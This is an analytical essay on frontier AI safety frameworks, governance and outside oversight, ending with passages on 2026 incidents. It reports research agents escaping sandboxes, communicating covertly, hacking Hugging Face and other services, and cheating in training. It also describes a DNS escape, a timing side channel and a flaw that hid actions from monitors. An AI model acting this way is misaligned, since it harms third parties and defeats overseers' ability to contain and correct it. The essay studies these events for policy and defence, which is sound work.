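Readers commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about what the original idea was. One quotes an earlier description of such commitments that said a developer would delay its models if it needed time to put protections in place. The commenter thinks it would be odd to read into this an unstated exception for when rivals aren't delaying. Others point out that the same text discussed escape clauses and described government policy as the main hope. Both readings are reasonable, but under either one, a promise that a company can revise when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little assurance.

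### Whether restraint by one developer lowers the risk

Critics of rules like these warn of a race to the bottom, in which each company weakens its safeguards because another has done so. OpenAI says it promised to stay more protective than a careless rival in order to avoid such a race. The promise slows the race but doesn't prevent it. If the least careful company lets 20% of attackers through, a second can relax to 19% and a third to 18%, and each can truthfully claim to be safer than the company it cites as its reason for relaxing.

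Developers reply that restraint by one company may not lower the total risk. If a rival's model is already on the market at 20%, it adds 0.02 attacks a year whether or not the careful developer releases its own model. Withholding that second model prevents at most a further 0.004 attacks a year. If defenders would have used it to prevent more than that, withholding it leads to more attacks overall.

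The calculation assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, which is the main point of disagreement. If the careful developer's example led the rival to halve its failure rate to 10%, the total would fall to 0.01. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He thinks Anthropic can influence other companies. He says he asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards.

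Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens and that its effects are usually good. He objects that Anthropic has to build frontier models to have this influence, which pushes other companies to build them faster. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think better practices elsewhere are worth the extra speed. He also disagrees with Amodei about whether developers can make the risks very small through competence and moderate caution, though he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

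Events in late 2026 count against the claim that competition makes pausing impossible. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and it later confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay proactive, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so a delay might have been especially unwelcome.

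These pauses were short, and nobody has shown how they affected rivals. A company that can pause for six weeks may be unable to do so for a year. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind.

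In the worked example, a common standard would reduce risk more than either company could alone. If both had to let no more than 5% of groups get through, the two models together would add at most about 0.01 attacks a year, compared with up to 0.024 if only one did. The standard would also make the marginal-risk clause less important, because a company that followed it would have fewer careless rivals to cite.

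### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a common standard, though it doesn't set a numerical limit on risk. Companies that sign it must define in advance their criteria for accepting each risk, and explain why a risk that meets them is acceptable. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may also include risk estimates. Companies must also judge whether the model's combined risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it before proceeding, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

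The code also requires a company's safety margin to cover the chance that a model becomes more capable after its assessment, that tests failed to bring out its full ability, and that attackers get around or switch off its safeguards. This is broader than OpenAI's published example, which covers only uncertainty about capability. In the worked estimate, this requirement would be a good reason to plan for more than 5% of groups getting through, even if 5% was the best guess.

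Under the code, the tiers should include at least one that the model hasn't reached. This could be a problem for Astra, because the top cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework is nearly identical to Critical. The public document is a summary, so the full version may include a higher tier. The code also allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk. But if a model has already reached the top tier, the scale can't help a company decide how much further risk to accept.

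### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators do use numbers. By convention, a failure that would make an airliner crash must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this from experience. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that a new design might have 100 such ways to fail and divided the allowance among them:

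(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses guidelines of at most one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radiation per 100,000 years. The United States has a little over 90 reactors. If each only just met these guidelines, the country could expect core damage about once a century and a large early release about once in a thousand years. The invented limit of 0.01 severe cyberattacks a year, or one a century, would be fairly lenient by nuclear standards, and it applies to a single model.

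British regulators combine a limit on risk with the reasonably practicable standard. In guidance first written for nuclear power, they treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. An AI developer could adopt the same structure even if its risk estimates were rough.

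The comparison holds in some ways. Nuclear regulators couldn't wait for enough meltdowns to measure how often they happen, so engineers broke accidents into steps and estimated how likely each step was, much as SaferAI does for cyberattacks. Those estimates were also uncertain, and regulators used them alongside engineering judgement.

AI developers, however, have much weaker data to work with. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, but nobody has a comparable record of criminal groups with access to a hacking AI. Developers may also replace a model within months, whereas an airliner's design may stay in service for decades. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

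The other difference is that people trying to misuse a model can look for its weakest safeguard, whereas equipment fails without intent. The one-in-a-billion figure covers failures of the aircraft, not sabotage, and nuclear regulators also deal with deliberate attacks separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, training and weapons, and tests the guards in mock assaults. This approach fits cyber misuse better than a probability of core damage does. A developer could likewise state which attackers its safeguards must stop, and hire testers with similar resources. The risk from stronger attackers would remain, as it does in nuclear power, where US operators don't have to defend their plants against enemy states.

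## Who decides, and who can check or overrule them

OpenAI didn't need a regulator's licence to release Astra, as a nuclear operator does to start a reactor. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the final decision belongs to its chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates.

### How a decision moves through OpenAI

By "OpenAI Leadership", OpenAI means the chief executive or his delegate. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation doesn't need majority support.

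The SAG has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, but it only advises on the release. Leadership can reject its recommendation or decide without it, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards on a hacking model insufficient and recommends releasing the model only to vetted customers, but the chief executive wants a general release. He can't openly waive the requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. But he makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, so he can conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. With no numerical standard, it would be hard to show that he had broken the rule rather than weighed the evidence differently.

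OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to record why Leadership rejected a recommendation, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore discover that OpenAI had released a model against the SAG's advice, and could report a suspected violation through the company's policy for raising concerns.

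It is uncertain how freely employees would use that right. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from working openly with outsiders.

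The SAG also depends on the staff who write its reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release, even one that the company's risk thresholds would allow, which is a power the SAG lacks.

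It doesn't have to use that power, though, and the framework doesn't require it to approve a model before release. Reversing the decision after release might be too late, because customers would keep any exploits they had already copied.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, must both approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. The officer can presumably hold up a report by refusing to approve it, which would give one official more formal power than OpenAI gives the whole SAG. But a Risk Report covers many models over several months, so approving a report isn't the same as approving a particular release.

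Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares, to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust's influence on any one release is indirect. It could appoint directors willing to stop a dangerous model, but they would still have to learn about the danger in time.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the response when a model came near a critical capability level. A model that had reached such a level could go on general release only after the appropriate body had found its safety case adequate. On paper this is stronger than advice, since a council could block a release by withholding approval. The company didn't explain how the councils would settle a disagreement or whether a senior executive could overrule them. The outside review of the current version, 3.1,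 found that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement.

At all three companies, the developer's own staff make the first decision. The companies differ mainly in whether a safety official or committee can stop a release without first persuading the chief executive.

### Whether advice is enough

The best argument for an advisory group is that it makes responsibility clear. If OpenAI releases a model that causes a disaster, the chief executive can't say that a committee outvoted him. Members of an advisory group may also speak more freely. If the SAG had a veto, each objection could block a launch, and members might keep their smaller doubts to themselves.

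The other argument is speed. In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra within a day of finding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Waiting for a committee to agree could have left a dangerous model running.

This is a good reason to let the chief executive stop something without the SAG, but not to let him release something without it, because a launch can nearly always wait a few days. OpenAI's framework also has a fast track for urgent cases, in which the SAG handles a report immediately and its chair coordinates with Leadership. A company that worried its committee would stall could set it a deadline and send the matter to the board if the committee missed it.

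The main objection to this arrangement is that it gives members an incentive to agree with leadership. A member who opposes two launches in one year relies on the person who wanted those launches for reappointment. Even if leadership never punished anyone, it could keep choosing people it finds reasonable, and after a few years the SAG would consist of people who rarely disagree with it.

A veto alone wouldn't fix this, because a chief executive who chooses the SAG's members can choose people who won't use it. Letting the Safety and Security Committee appoint some of the members for longer terms would probably help more. OpenAI could also require the committee's consent before releasing a model against the SAG's recommendation. The chief executive could still be more cautious than his advisers, and the board would hear about any disagreement before the launch.

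### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days of its release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and thereby violated SB 53, California's new frontier AI act. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards against misalignment in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

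The dispute concerns two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. In the safeguards column for a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the risks column, OpenAI explains that a model could get around sandboxes and monitoring if it had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

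OpenAI held that the phrase in the risk column limits the requirement in the safeguards column. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy and so didn't need the safeguards. Nolan reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

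The Midas Project's reading of the safeguards column is better than OpenAI's. A reason for a rule doesn't normally become a condition of the rule, and OpenAI could easily have written "if the model also has long-range autonomy". OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, where the requirement for a misalignment safeguards report appears under the heading of long-range autonomy. This suggests that OpenAI had models with both abilities in mind.

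The disputed line applies only to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to customers wouldn't have broken it. To prove a violation, someone would have to show that many employees were using the model, or that it was running at scale internally in some other way, without adequate safeguards.

OpenAI could probably have avoided most of the dispute by writing a safeguards report that claimed the model lacked autonomous capability and gave the evidence and its limitations. The framework accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment, so OpenAI could have done this even on the Midas Project's reading. On OpenAI's own reading, no report was necessary if it found that the model lacked autonomy.

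The difference matters because the evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in those tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

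OpenAI took opposite approaches to two uncertain findings about GPT-5.3-Codex. It required cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, even though it had no proof that it did. But it didn't require safeguards for autonomy, because it had no proof that the model was capable. Under the cyber rule, OpenAI would have required them unless its tests could rule the ability out, and substitute tests of uncertain quality probably couldn't.

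California hadn't announced any enforcement action over the allegation when the dispute became public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The disputed wording hasn't changed, and after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

The legal position changed in May 2026, when OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one it must follow under California law. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that reduce risk to acceptable levels, but doesn't tie the middle cyber tier to safeguards against misalignment. A watchdog would therefore find it harder to bring the same complaint today, though OpenAI could still be liable for misleading statements about its practices.

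### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In the second case, by contrast, The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed the delay in November.

OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision. Altman may have accepted a recommendation from the SAG or decided before it made one. Or the research team may have withdrawn the model before anyone asked the SAG about a release. The case is evidence that the SAG's advice can stop a launch only if the SAG recommended the delay. Even then, it wouldn't show what happens when the chief executive disagrees.

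The standard is only a little clearer. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it hasn't published how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, or how rarely a model must do so to pass. The result still fits the Preparedness Framework, because a model that ignores the limits of its task undermines the claim of instruction alignment.

OpenAI's description of its new safety reviews also leaves the SAG's role uncertain. OpenAI says determinations from these reviews "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG reviews every release the framework covers. The weaker wording may just reflect the large number of reviews during training, most of which wouldn't be release decisions. If it also applies to releases, the SAG has lost part of its role.

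The case is still good evidence that OpenAI can give up a planned launch for safety reasons, which critics of advisory bodies sometimes assume a company will never do. But OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face breach, with regulators and the press watching closely, so the same procedure might produce a different result under less pressure.

### What outsiders can examine and what they can change

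An outsider can correct a bad release decision only if they can discover the mistake and force the company to act. Suppose OpenAI releases a model because staff estimate that 5% of capable attackers will get past its safeguards, when the true figure is 20%. An auditor who checked whether OpenAI followed its procedures would find a complete safeguards report, a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive's approval, and would pass the company. An evaluator who attacked the safeguards might discover the error but have no power to stop the release.

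| Outside check | What the outsider examines | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI act | Whether the developer follows its own framework and describes it truthfully | Seek fines in court |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Whether OpenAI endangered and misled the public | Ask a judge to order changes |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer's compliance | Report failures |
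| European Commission | Compliance, and the risks of the model itself | Require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |
| White House accord | The developer's safety controls | Nothing legally binding |
| Embedded evaluators | Questions agreed with the developer | Publish findings, within agreed limits |

California's frontier AI act makes a developer's published framework enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law to Nolan as a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

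A court applying this law would mostly check procedure. It could decide whether OpenAI had written a report that its framework required, but it would struggle to decide whether the safeguards in that report "sufficiently minimized" a risk. This difficulty gives companies a reason to write vague promises. The rule at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was one of the more specific ones in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI's later legal document has no equivalent rule.

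After the Hugging Face breach, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and doesn't mention its frontier AI act. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

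Under the nuisance claim, a judge could find that OpenAI's testing endangered the public even if the SAG had approved every step. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

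These are allegations, and a court may take years to rule on them. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times. The suit also shows how hard it is for an outsider to get the evidence. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas mainly with public information, OpenAI's own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the office.

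From 2028, Illinois will require developers to undergo outside audits. Auditors can discover missing reports and ignored deadlines that a company would never publicise, which would have been useful in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But if they measure a company only against its own framework, they will have as much difficulty as a Californian court in applying words like "sufficiently". The value of the audits will depend largely on whether auditors may test the safeguards themselves or only read about them.

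The European Commission has the strongest powers over a release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

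The Commission can therefore disagree with the SAG about how much risk remains and act on its own view. It doesn't generally have to approve a model before release, so it will usually intervene afterwards. It also needs staff who can judge the evidence on models that change every few months. OpenAI has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks in Europe. OpenAI also promises to assess its own framework at least once a year and to write a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code.

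OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, so nobody can use it to block a release. OpenAI cites it as one reason for its new programme of outside assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Evaluators inside the company

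On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, the day California sued. OpenAI named four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
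- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total, which is much better access than outsiders have had before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had far worse judgement than human researchers.

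The assessors' access still falls short of an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standard exists yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

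The publishing rules are more balanced. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know where evidence was missing.

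Mother Jones objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the programme covers for it to be an independent investigation. That is a fair criticism of the programme as a check on OpenAI's honesty, because a company can steer assessors away from its worst problem. The criticism matters less for the technical findings. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors miss covert sabotage, that result is useful even if OpenAI chose the question.

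Mowshowitz points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is probably the largest gap. They might show that a safeguard is weaker than the SAG believed, but their assignments don't include finding out whether the SAG saw the right reports or whether Altman took its advice. Transluce may come closest to doing this in early 2027. It and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks, in which Transluce would get information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

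## Applying the test to training, internal use and released models

Most decisions under the Preparedness Framework concern releases, but a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it. During reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly runs commands and uses tools while the developer still knows little about its behavior. Testers switch off its refusals to find out what it can do, and employees give it access to real code and accounts. A developer may do all of this with a model it never intends to release.

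Outside testers face the same danger. On 29 July 2026, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident in its capture-the-flag tests of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain.

Version 2 of the framework partly covers training and internal use. It applies to significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. If OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it selects a checkpoint (a version saved during training) to assess before the model is finished. AI Lab Watch welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, which the beta version had covered in one sentence.

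But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model. A High model needs protection against misalignment only for large-scale internal use, so the company could train and test it with little beyond security controls against theft and intrusion.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the training tasks didn't give agents internet access or a way to contact one another. The agents found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another through a shared internal server that supplied software packages.

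An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a 5 July security incident on that server didn't grasp its extent. Staff repaired the server and restarted their cybersecurity tests. Within days, agents stuck on ExploitGym problems had regained internet access and begun looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July they started breaking into Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't name them.

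Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, nearly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet without permission.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have caught the agents, but it hadn't applied most of them to these tests.

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI normally used it | In the tests that led to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions, classifiers and automatic review of risky actions | Models that customers use | Not applied |
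| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Many training runs and most internal coding work | Not applied |
| Sandbox | Training and testing | Applied, but it contained unknown flaws |

OpenAI had a reason to leave off refusals and blocking classifiers, since these safeguards would keep a test from measuring the agent's full ability. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't affect its score, so OpenAI could have measured the same ability with the monitor running.

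The design of the test made the incident worse. ExploitGym's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, even on problems that looked impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears broken.

Training had also encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI later found that one training run contributing to the research model had increasingly rewarded elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files or probing network settings. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during the run. A safety test at the start of the run would have missed much of this, and a test required only before release would never have taken place.

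The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. If the research model was also High, the framework didn't clearly require safeguards against misalignment, because OpenAI could classify the tests as development rather than internal deployment. The breach is strong evidence that requiring these safeguards during development only once a model reaches Critical is too late.

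### Whether the production safeguards would have prevented it

On 1 September, OpenAI claimed that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the breach. It had already published some of the evidence. ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, and OpenAI's automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

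A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all unprotected runs would have attacked the infrastructure. With the safeguards, 1 run in 200 still would, so a single pass through 898 problems would produce four or five attempts. Even one success could have been too many, because the agents shared what they discovered.

The case for prevention therefore also depends on detection. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

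These are OpenAI's own figures, and the replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". The replay shows that the newer monitors would catch a repeat of the July incident. It is weaker evidence about the monitors OpenAI had in July, or about an attack that looks different. An alert also prevents a breach only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted effectively after the first signs in May.

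OpenAI's claim is still plausible, since the agents would have had to get past several more layers without anyone intervening for more than a day. If it is true, the main failure in July was that OpenAI ran some of its riskiest experiments without the adequate safeguards it already used for its customers' work.

### What version 2 requires of a Critical model

If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's interim rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". OpenAI expected to update the framework before it needed this rule. It also requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical.

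Under this wording, OpenAI could specify safeguards without having built them, although its separate rule for development would still require working ones. "Further development" might include all training and testing, or only training that makes the model more capable. A company that says it "expects" to update a document has not firmly committed to doing so.

The rule first mattered in August 2026, when Astra approached the threshold.

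| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored some under new controls |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
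| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and found its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra but never stopped it completely. In mid-August it reported that some of Astra's training and evaluations already met the stricter requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. It also continued smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. Fortune adds that other research and work on customer products continued.

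### Whether OpenAI followed the clause

OpenAI has not published anything called a Critical standard. The closest equivalents are two blog posts. In the August post, OpenAI required its strictest isolation for all work involving Astra, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. In the September post, it described what Astra's safeguards must achieve against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, it still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its April 2025 announcement.

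OpenAI can make a reasonable case that it complied. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard or include it in the framework. By its own account, OpenAI restarted the large run only after the new safety and security requirements were in place. It concluded that Astra was Critical only on 1 September. On a narrow reading, the duty to halt began that day, and by then the safeguards already existed.

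The argument that OpenAI did not comply starts from 7 August. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High once it could no longer rule High out. Under the same rule, it had to halt Astra's development once it couldn't rule out Critical. Some development continued, and on 18 August OpenAI was describing security requirements it had "defined and started implementing". OpenAI could reply that the work it allowed to continue already met those requirements.

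Critics can also say that OpenAI published a list of measures instead of a standard, which should let someone determine whether a given set of safeguards passes. Repeating the test for High would add nothing because that test sounds right for any level of dangerous capability, as AI Lab Watch noted in 2025. A more useful standard might require that teams of the strongest available models fail to escape the training environment in a stated number of attempts, and that staff can stop a run within a stated time.

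OpenAI's reading of the clause is defensible, mainly because the clause requires so little. But such a clause is meant to make a company settle its rules before it has a valuable model to approve. OpenAI settled the rules for Astra over about three weeks in August, when the model was already up for approval, so nobody outside the company could compare its decision with a standard written beforehand.

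### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has since adopted a more regular procedure, which requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs models as agents (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This is in addition to the safety reviews before internal use and before release.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a release, because the model changes while the case applies. When OpenAI approves a run, it can test only the model it has at the start, so it has to either argue that its containment will also work on the more capable model it expects at the end, or pause training at intervals to test again.

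The table lists claims that might support a simple case for a training run. The claims are illustrative, but the last column describes OpenAI's actual experience.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach the live internet | Attempts by other models to escape | Agents got out in both July and September |
| Monitors will notice an escape quickly | Drills and replays of past incidents | No reasoning monitor covered the July tests, but monitors caught the September escape within minutes |
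| Staff will stop the run in time | Drills with a measured response time | Staff missed early signs in May and took hours to stop the run in September |

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It gives them stored copies of web pages so they can still practise searching and browsing, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI has also surrounded the sandbox with virtual machines and a network barrier that cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. A model would have to get past several of these layers to escape.

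OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. This closes much of the gap behind the July incident, though OpenAI says its monitoring of frontier models covers only "most" internal and external deployment settings. When OpenAI announced the expanded monitoring in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company hadn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitored. Knowing that share would help outsiders judge the size of the remaining gap.

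### The September escape and the pause

The new rules failed their first serious test within weeks, when a research model in training reached a chatbot outside OpenAI on 20 September. The model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

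The run then continued for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down by hand. It should have stopped automatically, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that its failure to do so led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

A training run that reaches the internet against its restrictions seems to fall under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts. If the rule applied, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. Better monitoring had cut detection time from weeks in July to minutes in September, but OpenAI had no dependable way to ensure that a run was stopped after an alert.

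OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* relays the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In one experiment, they passed information between isolated environments through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

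OpenAI says that it fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes effort to exploit, or an easy one that monitors would detect. The agents' success is a good reason to test containment this way, but it also suggests that the next, more capable model may find flaws that these agents missed.

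METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found problems in a pilot review earlier in the year, which they reported on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

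This affects how strong OpenAI's detection times are as evidence. The company can time only the escapes that its monitors caught, such as the one they took 15 minutes to flag in September.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a run

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. If a monitor or a researcher has ordered the job to stop, the software refuses further requests. OpenAI says the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after the order.

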